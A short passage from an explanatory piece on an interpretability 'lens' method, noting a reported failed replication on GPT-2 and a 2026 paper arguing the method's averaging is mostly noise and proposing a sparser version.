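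Two sources also suggest that the method needs work. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the lens failed to replicate on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues studied mostly large models and don't know how the J-space depends on size, so the failure could be due to the model or to the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that much of the average in the formula is noise, because the useful effects come mainly from pairs of nearby positions and from a few particular positions in the text. It proposes building the lens only from the pairs with the strongest effects. A less noisy lens might succeed on some of the swaps that failed, including those for numbers.
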